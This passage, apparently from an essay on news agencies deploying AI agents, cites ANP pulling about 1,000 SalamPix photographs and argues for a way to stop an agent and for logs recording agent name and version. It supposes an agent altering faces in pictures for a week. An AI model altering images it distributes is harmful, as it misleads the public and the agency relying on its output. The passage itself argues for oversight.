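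The organisation also needs someone who can stop the agent and knows which pictures it has already sent. When ANP lost confidence in SalamPix, it could search its database for the supplier's name and remove about 1,000 photographs. If an agency's agent had been altering faces for a week, the agency would need to search for the pictures by the agent's name and version, which would work only if the log had recorded both from the first day.
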